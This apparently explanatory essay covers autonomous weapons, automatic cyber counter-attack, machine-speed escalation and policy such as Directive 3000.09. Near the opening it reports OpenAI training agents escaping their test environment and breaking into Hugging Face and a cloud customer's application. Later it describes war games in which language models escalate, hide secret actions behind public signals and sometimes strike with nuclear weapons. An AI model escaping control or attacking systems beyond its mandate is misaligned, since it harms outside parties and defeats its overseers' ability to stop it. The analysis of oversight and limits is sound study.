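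California's attorney general sued OpenAI on November 16, claiming that the attack was foreseeable because the company knew its models were dangerous and ran them in a flawed test environment, as reported in TRT Haber's *OpenAI'a yapay zeka modellerinin geliştirme sürecindeki güvenlik eksiklikleri nedeniyle dava açıldı*. OpenAI rejects the allegations, and no court has tested them. The June 27 alert helps California's case, but a company that knows its agents misuse an internal system does not necessarily know that they will attack another company.

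OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity after a severe alert if they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a clear improvement on a rule that leaves everything to judgment. But the agents keep running if the person on call is asleep, and the attack that Amazon recorded took less than half that time. In September, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped during training. California alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours until people stopped it, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

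OpenAI says it is working towards automatic shutdown for severe cases. The argument for this is strong, because a false alarm would lose the company some research time and hurt nobody else. People could then take as long as they needed to decide whether to restart the test.

### Blocking an attack and striking back

Stopping your own test or disconnecting your own laptop affects computers you are responsible for. Some people want defensive software to also disable the computer an attack comes from, even if it belongs to someone else. In 2014 Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the National Security Agency, told *Wired* that the agency was developing a program called MonsterMind that could do this without human involvement. The agency did not confirm his claim.

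The main argument for automatic counter-attack is its speed. Suppose an agent is disrupting a city's water supply through a server abroad. Each time the defenders block one route, the agent finds another in 29 seconds. A request for foreign police to shut down the server might take days. If software could do it within a second, the attack might end before anyone ran out of water, and the threat of instant retaliation might deter the next attacker.

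Disabling a server stops an attack only if the server controls it. Disabling the computer that first sent out NotPetya would not have stopped the malware once its copies were spreading by themselves. An agent can also keep copies on several servers, and a careful attacker would prepare them in advance. Defenders would then need to enter more computers in more countries, and the owners may know nothing about the attack.

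The main problem is that attackers usually work through computers they have taken over, so software can trace an attack to the right machine and still harm the wrong person. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents had taken over an application that belonged to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and used it as a base for part of the attack. If Hugging Face had used a program that automatically disabled the source, it might have disabled that customer's application. If the program had traced the attack further, it would have targeted OpenAI, which wasn't trying to harm Hugging Face and would probably have stopped the agents after a phone call. When the companies compared their evidence on July 20, they found the connection within a day.

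An attacker can also plant false clues. The program that disrupted the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in South Korea contained code that pointed to North Korean hackers, but American prosecutors later charged Russian officers with the attack. If a system retaliated automatically in response to such clues, the attacker could choose which country it struck.

Even a well-meant program can cause damage on other people's computers. In August 2003 someone released Welchia, which copied itself from computer to computer, deleted a harmful program called Blaster and installed the missing patch. Its traffic clogged networks, including one that the US Navy used.

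The FBI took a more careful approach in April 2021, when it removed malicious code from hundreds of hacked American mail servers without asking the owners first. A judge had approved the operation, and agents had tested their method beforehand. The removal came weeks after the original attacks, too late to protect emails the hackers had already copied, but it prevented further use of the code. It also left a clear record of who had asked for permission and who had given it.

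### What the Tallinn Manual and states say

The best-known guide to the law is the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), which a group of legal experts wrote at the invitation of a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. It is not a treaty, so states are free to disagree with it. The manual treats blocking an attack inside a state's own network as raising few legal problems. Disabling a computer in another country can violate that country's sovereignty, so a state needs a legal justification for it.

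One possible justification is a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state takes to make another state stop breaking the law. Under the manual, a countermeasure must be directed at the responsible state, be proportionate to the injury, and not serve as punishment. The state taking it should normally give a warning first, but may skip the warning when the matter is urgent. If it blames the wrong country, it has broken the law itself. Private companies may not take countermeasures on their own.

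Software might be able to respect a preset limit on damage. Establishing that a foreign government is behind an attack would be much harder, since it took the United States and Britain months to do so for NotPetya. The exception for urgent cases allows a state to skip the warning, but the state must still identify the right opponent.

The manual also recognises a plea of necessity. A state may act when an essential interest is in grave and imminent danger and nothing else will help, even if it has not identified the attacker. This fits the example of the water supply better than countermeasures do. But the state must not seriously harm another country's essential interests, and an automatic program might not detect that the server it is about to disable also stores a hospital's records.

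Governments disagree on how far these limits go. Britain said in 2018 that it does not accept a separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace, and that a state need not always give warning before a countermeasure. France took the stricter view in 2019 that a state can violate French sovereignty simply by penetrating French computer systems. If British software automatically disabled a server in France, the two governments could disagree on whether this broke international law.

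American law generally forbids companies to break into an attacker's computer. A bill in Congress would have allowed some forms of this if companies notified the FBI first, but it never passed. Japan passed a law in May 2025 that lets the police and armed forces disable servers used in serious attacks, including servers abroad. They normally need prior approval from an independent commission, but in an emergency they can act first and report afterwards. Speed will put the most pressure on this exception, because almost any attack by an agent can look like an emergency to the people who have to stop it.

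## How automatic responses can escalate

If a program strikes back at a foreign server without human approval, the server owner's software may strike back in turn. Armed machines can escalate in the same way. Suppose two navies patrol either side of a disputed line with uncrewed boats. The first navy has programmed its boats to jam the radio of any boat that crosses the line, and to return fire if shot at. The second navy expects an attack to begin with jamming, so it has programmed its boats to fire at any boat that jams them. A current carries one of the second navy's boats, which has a faulty compass, 300 metres across the line, and a minute later six boats are shooting at each other.

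Officers approved each of these rules, and each looks reasonable by itself, but nobody ordered a battle. A 2023 article from NDU Press, the publisher for the US military's National Defense University, distinguishes two ways this can happen. Accidental escalation starts with something nobody meant to do, like the boat's drift. Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that one side doesn't intend as escalation, like the first navy's jamming. A better compass would have prevented the drift. The first navy would have needed to know the second navy's rules to see the danger in jamming, and navies usually keep such rules secret.

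### Replies that grow or die out

A simple model shows when such an exchange gets out of hand. Each reply is the last action multiplied by a number called the gain:

size of the nth reply = size of the first action × gainⁿ

If each reply is 1.2 times as large as the action it answers (a gain of 1.2), the sixtieth reply is about 56,000 times as large as the first action. At a gain of 0.8, the replies shrink to almost nothing, and the whole exchange adds up to five times the first action.

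The time between replies determines how far the escalation goes before anyone can step in. The table assumes that a person needs one minute to understand what is happening and stop it. The 29 seconds in the second row is how long an attacking AI agent took to change tactics after a defence blocked it.

| Time between replies | Replies before the person acts | Latest reply at a gain of 1.2 | Latest reply at a gain of 0.8 |
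|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 60 | 56,000 times the first action | Almost nothing |
| 29 seconds | 2 | 1.4 times | 0.6 times |
| 1 day | None | No reply yet | No reply yet |

A gain above one doesn't require aggressive orders. Both navies may want their boats to answer with equal force, but if the software counts some near misses as hits and overestimates every attack by 20 per cent, the gain is 1.2. But one careful side can end the exchange. If one navy replies at 1.2 and the other at 0.8, each pair of replies multiplies the force by 0.96, so the fighting slowly dies out.

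Automatic responses escalated harmlessly on Amazon in 2011, when two booksellers used software to set their prices for a biology book, *The Making of a Fly*. One seller's software set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, while the other's software kept its price just below the first. The price passed $23 million before anyone corrected it. Prices changed only about once a day, so the sellers had weeks to step in, but apparently neither was watching.

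The model leaves out most of what would limit a real clash. If the first action is one missile, the 38th reply would take more than 1,000, so stocks would run out. Missiles and boats also need time to arrive, so one reply a second is realistic only for things like jamming, close-range gunfire and attacks on networks. Finally, a commander may choose to accept a loss without replying, or a government may decide that the disputed line isn't worth a war.

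### The stock-market crash of May 6, 2010

Paul Scharre calls a conflict that spirals at machine speed a "flash war". He argues in Foreign Policy that the advantage of faster reactions pushes armed forces to hand decisions to machines, and that accidents could then make a conflict spiral out of control. He compares this with stock markets, where trading programs have caused crashes within minutes.

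The best-known of these crashes happened on May 6, 2010. The official account is *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the American regulators for futures and shares. The crash began with a fund manager who wanted to sell 75,000 E-Minis, contracts whose value follows an index of large American companies. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the fund used a program that sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

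This rule normally protects the market, because the program sells less when fewer people are trading. But that afternoon, high-speed trading programs were passing the same contracts back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster, even though few people wanted to buy and keep the contracts. The times below come from the official account, as FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* and Mother Jones (2010) summarise it.

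| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2:32 p.m. | The fund's program starts selling |
| 2:45:28 | The exchange's computers stop E-Mini trading for five seconds |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and prices stabilise |
| 2:51 | The fund's program stops, after selling into a rising market for several minutes |

The five-second pause was too short for most people to find out what was going on, but it seems to have worked because it interrupted the chain of replies and gave buyers a chance to come back.

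The pause covered only the E-Mini, though. In the market for individual shares, many firms' own safety limits made their programs stop trading, which left so few buyers that some shares briefly sold for a cent. These separate pauses made things worse, whereas a single pause for everybody had helped the E-Mini market. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that in June 2010 regulators approved a common rule that stops trading in a share on all American markets for five minutes if its price moves 10 per cent within five minutes.

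People still argue about the cause. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected that the fund's contracts were only 1.3 per cent of the day's E-Mini trading. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because a small first action can be enough to set off a crash when the gain is above one. The regulators found no market manipulation, but in 2015 American prosecutors charged a British trader, Navinder Sarao, with using fake orders that contributed to the crash. In 2016 he pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing fake orders. Charging him took five years, even though exchanges record every order. After a clash between two navies, each side's investigators would have only their own side's records.

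### Why a war is not a stock market

Scharre points out that battlefields have no circuit breakers like those that stop trading. An exchange can stop everyone at once, and traders accept this because they want a working market the next day. Two enemies have no common authority that can impose a pause, and each may suspect that the other will use one to reload. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades after the 2010 flash crash, but the sinking of a ship can't be undone.

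Other differences make a flash war less likely than a flash crash. Trading programs deal with each other all day, while hostile forces mostly keep their distance and can run out of ammunition. There is no well-documented case of opposing autonomous weapons escalating in this way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, worries about commanders who rely on machine recommendations under pressure. But he also said in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that there are still too few concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or escalate a war.

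Fast fighting could also be hard to end, as CNAS (2021), another Washington institute, has warned. If leaders agree on a ceasefire at noon, a drone that lost its radio link at 11:50 may still attack at 12:10. The other side might reasonably conclude that its enemy has broken the agreement.

### War games with people and with language models

Since there are no real cases to study, researchers have turned to war games. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues, describes one run by RAND, an American research institute. In a crisis involving conventional weapons, players chose how much autonomy to give their systems and used that choice to signal resolve. The speed of the systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended.

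The players had a sensible reason for choosing more autonomy, because giving up control can make a threat more believable. Herman Kahn, a Cold War strategist, described a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window. The other driver then has more reason to believe he won't turn away, but if both drivers do this, they will crash. RAND also concluded that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. A captain who sees enemy boats slow down and switch on their lights may recognise an offer to stop, while targeting software may only classify the boats as easier to hit. The evidence comes from one exploratory game, so it shows that people can enter such a clash unintentionally but gives little idea of how often they would.

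In more recent games, language models play the leaders. Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries, and found that all five models they tested tended to escalate. Those models are now well out of date, but *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer ones from three companies (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) in 21 games with 329 turns in total. Each model played the leader of a nuclear power. On every turn it assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a secret action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time, choosing from 30 actions that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war.

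No model gave in or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the violence. Threats led to a stronger response more often than to compliance. Strategic nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. Deadlines changed the results a great deal. Without a deadline, Claude won all its games against the other models and GPT-5.2 won none. With one, Claude won only a third of its games and GPT-5.2 won three quarters. Payne describes a model that seemed passive in open-ended games but would use strategic nuclear weapons when a deadline meant defeat. An armed force that tests such software only in calm conditions could therefore badly misjudge what it will do in a crisis.

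The design of the games may explain some of the aggression. The instructions gave one country a leader who tolerated risk, and each game ended with a winner, so a model that backed down was likely to lose. A real leader who gives up an island will still be alive and may win the next election. Because the turns had no fixed length in seconds, Payne's results are evidence about the gain, meaning how strongly the models replied, rather than about the danger of speed. Payne cites Lamparth and colleagues (2024), who found language models significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

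Planners can use a simulated crisis to find dangerous sequences of events they had missed, but not to determine how likely those sequences are. Simulations should be more useful for testing fixed rules than for predicting what leaders will do, because a navy can run the same software in the simulation as on its boats, thousands of times. But the navy would still have to guess the enemy's rules.

### When nobody has died

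Uncrewed weapons might also calm a crisis. In June 2019, Iran shot down an American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike Iran, then called it off. He said the attack would have killed about 150 people, which was not proportionate to the loss of an unmanned drone. He would probably have found it much harder to hold back if a pilot had died. In *Wargame of Drones* (2022), the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg found that national security professionals escalated less after losing a drone than after losing a crewed aircraft.

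In the model, a loss without deaths lowers the gain. But governments may also take more risks with drones, and enemies may shoot at them more readily. RAND's game suggested that crewed systems may deter attacks better, perhaps because an attacker knows that killing a crew could start a war. Drones could therefore cause more clashes while making each one less dangerous. That may still be better overall, because ten clashes at a gain of 0.8 add up to fifty times the size of the first action, while a single clash at 1.2 exceeds that total by the thirteenth reply.

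The calming effect also depends on someone noticing that nobody has died and deciding that this matters. Trump had hours to do this. A program that returns fire at anyone who attacks "our aircraft" would respond the same way to an attack on a drone as to one on a crewed jet, unless its designers had programmed it to distinguish between them.

### Rules for automatic replies

Two navies that fire only in reply can still start a fight, because either can reply to a false alarm. A large fleet will have some false alarms even if each boat rarely makes a mistake.

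Whether an automatic response escalates a fight may depend largely on what it hits. When a tank's Trophy system destroys an incoming rocket, the enemy loses only the rocket, so he has little new reason to retaliate. If the tank also fired automatically at the people who launched the rocket, they or their comrades would probably fire back. Automatic interception is therefore much less likely to start a spiral than automatic return fire, which is a good reason to leave the decision to return fire to the crew.

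Where automatic return fire is necessary, a navy can limit its size. If the software replies with no more than 80 per cent of the force it estimates the enemy used, it can overestimate each attack by up to 25 per cent without replying with more force than the enemy did use. A stricter limit would make the software stop after a fixed number of shots, say ten, until an officer approves ten more. An enemy who knows this could use up the allowance with decoys, so the limit should apply only to return fire and leave the boats free to shoot down incoming missiles.

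A navy can also enforce a pause without a referee by making its software wait ten minutes before each shot in reply. Sixty replies, thirty from each side, would then take five hours even if the other navy answered instantly. This works only if the enemy, too, fires only in reply. If the enemy keeps firing during the pause, the clash is probably no longer a misunderstanding, and an officer should be able to end the pause early.

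### Hotlines and the US-China incident channel

A pause is most useful if the two sides talk during it. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government needed almost twelve hours to receive and decode a long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two countries set up a hotline the next year. But a hotline helps only if somebody answers. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Even a five-minute call can't replace the pause, because machines that exchange one reply a second would exchange 300 in that time.

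In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for incidents involving AI and to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). If two patrol boats were shooting at each other, the military line might well be more useful than the AI channel. The White House said the AI channel was for "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term "super intelligence", while the Chinese government wrote "AI incidents", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

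Deciding what counts as an incident is harder. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said a likely trigger would be an AI agent that breaks into computer systems in either country. He said both governments would first have to make companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Such reports can come late. OpenAI did not connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until a week after it ended, so before then it had nothing to report to the US or Chinese government.

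The channel may not exist yet. On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen nine days later. Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

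Bessent went further, saying both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reported that this agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. Even if both governments keep to it, it would not cover the two navies in the example, because neither jamming a boat nor shooting back at the jammer is a major operation. A written version could cover such cases by limiting how many automatic replies can occur before a person has to approve the next one.

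## Limits set before the machines are released

When warfare is too fast for people to judge each attack as it happens, the main answer is to decide beforehand what a machine may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A navy that allows its boats ten automatic shots can make that decision in harbour, where its officers have time to debate it. Ship crews also set limits in advance when they write rules for automatic missile defence. This is harder with a drone that searches the countryside, because the people who set its limits know much less about who will be there.

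### Five limits on a search

Suppose a commander wants to destroy a missile launcher hidden behind the front. She has a drone that carries several small guided bombs and can choose targets by itself. If she lets it attack any large military vehicle, it may hit a fire engine. If she allows only a launcher with its missile raised, it should make fewer mistakes, but it will not attack a launcher that is driving away.

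Next she draws a boundary on a map and sets a time when the drone must stop searching. Both limits reduce the number of civilians it can come across. She can also cap the number of attacks, say at two, a crude limit that holds even if all her other judgments are wrong.

Finally, she can give the drone conditions for stopping. It might break off if it loses track of its own position, or if it detects three launchers where she expected one, since that probably means the software is misidentifying something. The launcher rule requires only a count, so it can work even when the software can't detect its own mistake.

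### From 25 square kilometres to four

A simple estimate shows how much the boundary matters:

average number of wrong attacks = area × civilian vehicles per km² × false-match rate

The false-match rate is the share of civilian vehicles that the software mistakes for a target. In an invented example, a drone with a false-match rate of 2 per cent searches 25 km² containing two civilian vehicles per km². It passes 50 vehicles and attacks one of them on average. If it searches only 4 km², it passes eight and the average falls to 0.16, or about one wrong attack in every six missions.

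If the mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 64 per cent on the larger search and 15 per cent on the smaller one. The larger search also has a 26 per cent chance of two or more wrong attacks. A cap of one attack would prevent a second mistake, but the one attack allowed could still be wrong.

The smaller area is an improvement only if the commander has reason to think the launcher is there. If the launcher could be anywhere in the 25 km², a search of 4 km² has a 16 per cent chance of covering the right place, so she cuts both her chance of success and the danger to civilians by 84 per cent. But if an intercepted radio message makes it 80 per cent likely that the launcher is in the smaller area, she loses a fifth of her chance of success and still avoids 84 per cent of the wrong attacks. An hour spent locating the launcher may therefore protect more civilians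 than an hour watching the drone.

The time limit matters because traffic keeps moving. If eight new vehicles enter the small area every 15 minutes, a drone that stays for 15 minutes encounters 16 vehicles, while one that stays for an hour encounters 40. The longer stay raises the average number of wrong attacks from 0.32 to 0.8, almost as many as in one quick pass over the large area.

These limits partly make up for the lack of time to decide during fast fighting, but they help less with large numbers of machines. If the commander sends 100 drones, each to make one quick pass over its own 4 km², she should expect 16 wrong attacks. She therefore needs a limit for the whole operation as well as one for each drone. Setting careful limits also takes time. An officer who needs ten minutes to check one area for schools, camps and traffic would need almost 17 hours to check 100 areas.

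### When the estimate is wrong

The commander chose her limits using a picture of the area that may be out of date by the time the drone arrives. The table shows how the average changes if the drone attacks everything it takes for a target.

| Situation | Area | Civilian vehicles per km² | False-match rate | Average number of wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large search | 25 km² | 2 | 2% | 1 |
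| Small search | 4 km² | 2 | 2% | 0.16 |
| Small search, families fleeing by car | 4 km² | 20 | 2% | 1.6 |
| Small search, fresh snow | 4 km² | 2 | 30% | 2.4 |
| Small search, families fleeing through snow | 4 km² | 20 | 30% | 24 |

Old information can also ruin the plan without changing any figure in the table. If the launcher left overnight, the small search is just as dangerous to civilians but can no longer succeed. The military gain that justified the danger is gone, and the drone has no way to detect this.

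The families in their cars raise the average tenfold, even though the drone works as it did in tests. In the snow, the number of civilians is what the planners expected, but the software has not been tested in those conditions. A stopping rule could help in both cases. If planners expect eight vehicles and the drone counts 30, it can break off, whatever the reason for the extra vehicles. The cap on attacks is most valuable in the last row, where it would reduce the possible number of wrong attacks from 24 to two.

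Losing the radio link makes each of these problems worse, because nobody can update the drone when something changes. The commander may learn about the families five minutes after launch and be unable to act on it. Jamming can also affect satellite navigation. A drone flying at 50 metres per second without an accurate position can be three kilometres outside its boundary after a minute.

### Who may switch it on, and how to stop it

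Armed forces also have to decide who may activate the drone, and they could tie this to the size of the possible mistake. A platoon leader might have authority to release one drone over 1 km² for ten minutes, while a hundred drones over a district would need a general's approval. The general has lawyers and analysts, but the platoon leader may be the only one who can see that a bus has just stopped on the road. Under a sensible rule, the general would set the limits and the platoon leader would confirm just before launch that the general's assumptions still hold, since the approval is worth much less if nobody has checked them for six hours.

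Stopping a drone after launch is simple if its communications link works. If the link may fail, the designers have to decide what the drone will do when it receives no orders. One drone could carry on until it receives an order to stop. Another could need fresh permission every two minutes and fly home if none arrives. Jamming can block the order to stop the first drone, but the second would still fly home when its permission ran out.

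The second design is safer for civilians, but it lets an enemy defeat the drone with an ordinary jammer, and jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomous drones. The commander could compromise by letting the drone finish an attack on a vehicle that a person has already marked, while forbidding it to look for new ones. That would work well for a single launcher but would be nearly useless against launchers that appear only after the link has failed.

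### What tests can establish

The estimate of one wrong attack or 0.16 depends on the false-match rate, which testers have to measure. If the software examines about 150 different civilian vehicles in a test without a mistake, the testers can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 2 per cent. To show that it is below 0.1 per cent, they need about 3,000 vehicles without a mistake. These figures are valid only for conditions like those in the test, so a perfect result in July provides almost no evidence about how the software will perform in January.

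Directive 3000.09, the U.S. Department of Defense's main policy on autonomous weapons, requires realistic tests that include an enemy who adapts, for instance by using decoys. After a change to the software, testers must check that it has not weakened important safety features. The directive also requires that programmers be able to retrain the software quickly on new data. Testing and rapid retraining are both reasonable requirements, but they conflict, because an army that updates its software every week to keep up with enemy decoys may never have a version that it has tested for more than a week.

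Hegseth's September directive on counter-drone equipment adds to this problem. ExecutiveGov reports that it requires officials to reuse other services' clearances for commanders who face the same threat. The threat may be the same over a desert and a town, but the danger to bystanders is quite different. A good official would notice this difference, but would have to do so quickly.

The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI.

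Ten officials are too few for a percentage to mean much. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and they included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons. The staffing figures are more worrying. The office that helps to teach these principles had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and the auditors thought it was unlikely to fill the rest.

### Records that survive the drone

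An armed force can learn from a mistake only if it can find out what happened, but a one-way drone destroys the data it recorded when it explodes. It could send its last images back to base before impact, though jamming may block them, or pass them to a nearby drone that might survive and bring them back.

Records that people make on the ground are easier to keep. A useful record would include the limits, the reasons for them, the age of the information behind them, the software version, and the names of the people who set the limits and activated the drone. If the commander wrote "eight vehicles expected, last counted at 6 a.m.", an investigator could judge whether it was reasonable to rely on that count at noon. Without the note, the commander may sincerely remember knowing more than she did.

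Directive 3000.09 requires technology that the relevant staff can audit and explain. It doesn't list what a weapon must record about each attack, and it leaves the standards for collecting data after deployment to the Pentagon's head of operational testing.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The directive makes several of these limits policy. An autonomous weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must end the attack or get an operator's input before continuing. The directive doesn't specify a cap on the number of attacks, though the "other relevant environmental and operational constraints" it mentions could include one.

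The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", does not specify which levels are appropriate. This is reasonable, because a gun that defends a ship and a drone that searches a valley need different kinds of judgment. But it also means that two officials could disagree about whether the large search, with its average of one wrong attack, complies. The directive also requires failures to be reduced to "acceptable levels" but gives no number.

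The Pentagon requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before the armed forces may use them. The heads of policy and research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff give the first approval. For the second, the head of acquisition replaces the head of research. They check, among other things, whether the weapon keeps to its limits of time and area, whether its design accounts for the danger to people who are not targets, and whether lawyers have reviewed it. A weapon needs a new review if its software, targets or surroundings change substantially.

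The exemption for supervised local defence against time-critical or saturation attacks applies only if the target is "materiel", meaning equipment. Phalanx firing at a missile meets this condition. But the American military also uses the word for ships and aircraft, so the exemption probably covers some targets with people inside, such as the Tornado that a Patriot battery shot down in 2003.

The directive also exempts networked defences located away from the base they protect, whose operators may have a poorer view of the base's surroundings. Another exemption covers supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels. This exemption doesn't require a time-critical or saturation attack, which is odd, since losing a drone costs only money and would seem to justify less haste.

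A drone that can choose its own targets does not need the review if the armed forces intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security's account of the Altius drone shows that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons can be very similar. Commanders need approval to switch such a drone to autonomous attacks, but only that rule keeps a human in the loop. Nothing in the machine prevents the switch, and a commander who is losing a battle may be tempted to make it without approval. The deputy defense secretary can also waive the senior review when there is an urgent military need.

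The directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Michael Horowitz, who ran the Pentagon office that handled the 2023 revision (Breaking Defense, 2023). Horowitz, one of the two researchers behind the nine-country experiment on automation bias, also told DefenseScoop that the directive leaves out cyber capabilities because other policies already govern them. Human Rights Watch acknowledged that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical dangers. Both descriptions seem right, because the directive requires officials to ask good questions before they approve a weapon but still lets them approve almost any weapon.

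### An update that was due in September

By 2026, officials and senators agreed that the directive was out of date, but not on what was wrong with it. Senator Joni Ernst, a Republican, warned at a hearing in May that the Pentagon was combining AI targeting with autonomous munitions faster than the directive's drafters had expected. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, replied that the policy "absolutely needs updating" (Military Times, *Pentagon policy isn’t keeping pace with autonomous weapons, senators argue*, 2026). He cited new technology, what enemies might do and lessons from the war with Iran. He expected the policy to distinguish several levels of risk and to change more often.

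The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) then ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. A law firm wrote on Mondaq that the update might radically change the American approach. No new version appears to have been published by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have finished a new one without releasing it.

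The memorandum hints at what the update should contain. It calls for AI to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it when necessary. It doesn't specify when correction must be possible. If operators must be able to correct a drone in flight, one that searches for targets on its own without a radio link is not controllable. But almost any drone is controllable if operators only need to be able to fix its software before the next flight.

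The memorandum's section on accountability deals mainly with censorship, surveillance and the privacy of Americans, and would do little for the family of a farmer abroad whom a drone has killed by mistake. But the memorandum also orders, within 120 days, standard methods for testing AI in national security, which could help whoever has to measure a false-match rate.

Meanwhile, the Autonomous Warfare Command, which will use the weapons, is being set up. Vincent reported that Project Agincourt planned to send the armed forces its guidance on the command by December 4 and to discuss the command's legal powers with Congress by the end of that month. If the directive is still unfinished, the command's planners will have to guess what its weapons will be allowed to do.

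### The new targeting doctrine

The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, which tells staff how to choose and attack targets, changed faster than the directive. Officials approved a revision in April 2026 without announcing it, and Bloomberg later reviewed it. A chapter on the future warns that the speed of war and other countries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's copy of the Bloomberg story.

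When Bloomberg asked about this, a Pentagon official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The reply doesn't strictly contradict the doctrine, because the doctrine describes a possible future and the official was describing the present. Whether the official's promise would allow the commander's searching drone depends on which decisions count as critical. It would rule the drone out if every choice of target is critical, but allow it if the only critical decision is switching the drone on.

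The official's claim also holds only if it excludes older weapons such as Phalanx in automatic mode. The official may not count Phalanx as AI, since it follows rules that people wrote decades ago. But then the promise is about a type of software rather than how much control people have, and most people probably wouldn't understand it that way.

The doctrine is more cautious than its most quoted sentence. It warns against relying too much on AI without human oversight, says that automation doesn't replace human thinking, and keeps commanders responsible for the timing and effects of attacks whatever tools they use. It also says that AI raises serious moral and legal problems and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't supply them. Its reason for full autonomy is speed, which is a strong reason in missile defence but a much weaker one in planned attacks.

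### The dispute with Anthropic

A company that supplies the software can also try to set limits. The Pentagon used Anthropic's Claude models in the war with Iran. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that humans should make the final decision to use force, according to NDTV. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply chain risk after the company refused to allow the use of Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, according to The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands*.

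The June memorandum requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that soldiers depend on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. It also requires them to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy.

The rule against secret changes is useful for safety, because a test is of little use if the supplier can alter the software the next day. There is also a good argument for the rule against disabling the software. A unit under fire can't have its defences depend on a company's decision in San Francisco, and voters can't remove the company's directors. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat, said at the May hearing that a private company should not decide the rules, but that Congress should provide some.

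On the other hand, the company may know better than its customer how often the software fails. Amodei's objection was partly a claim about reliability, and tests could settle that part. Suppose Anthropic had measured a false-match rate of 10 per cent and the Pentagon assumed 2 per cent. The large search would then lead to five wrong attacks on average, when the Pentagon expected one. Even if the government has the final say, it should ask the company for the figure.

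### What the Red Cross wants to ban

The ICRC thinks national policies are not enough and wants a treaty. Its 2021 proposal would ban autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects their users can't sufficiently predict. It would restrict all other autonomous weapons.

The clearest argument for the second ban is that a sensor may not detect when a person stops being a lawful target. A soldier who is wounded or surrendering is no longer a lawful target, but he may have much the same shape and heat as he did a minute earlier. A missile launcher usually remains a lawful target as long as it can fire. Autonomous weapons would still kill people under this ban, because many military vehicles have people inside, but they would not be used against the targets whose legal status changes fastest and is hardest for a sensor to detect.

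For other autonomous weapons, the ICRC proposes limits much like the commander's. It would restrict them to objects that are military by nature and to places without civilians, and limit the area, duration and scale of their use. People would have to supervise them and be able to step in or switch them off in time. Applied strictly, these rules would allow Phalanx on the open sea and forbid both the small and the large search, because both areas have civilian traffic. The American directive forbids neither search and would let senior officials approve an autonomous weapon that targets people.

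### Two more years of talks in Geneva

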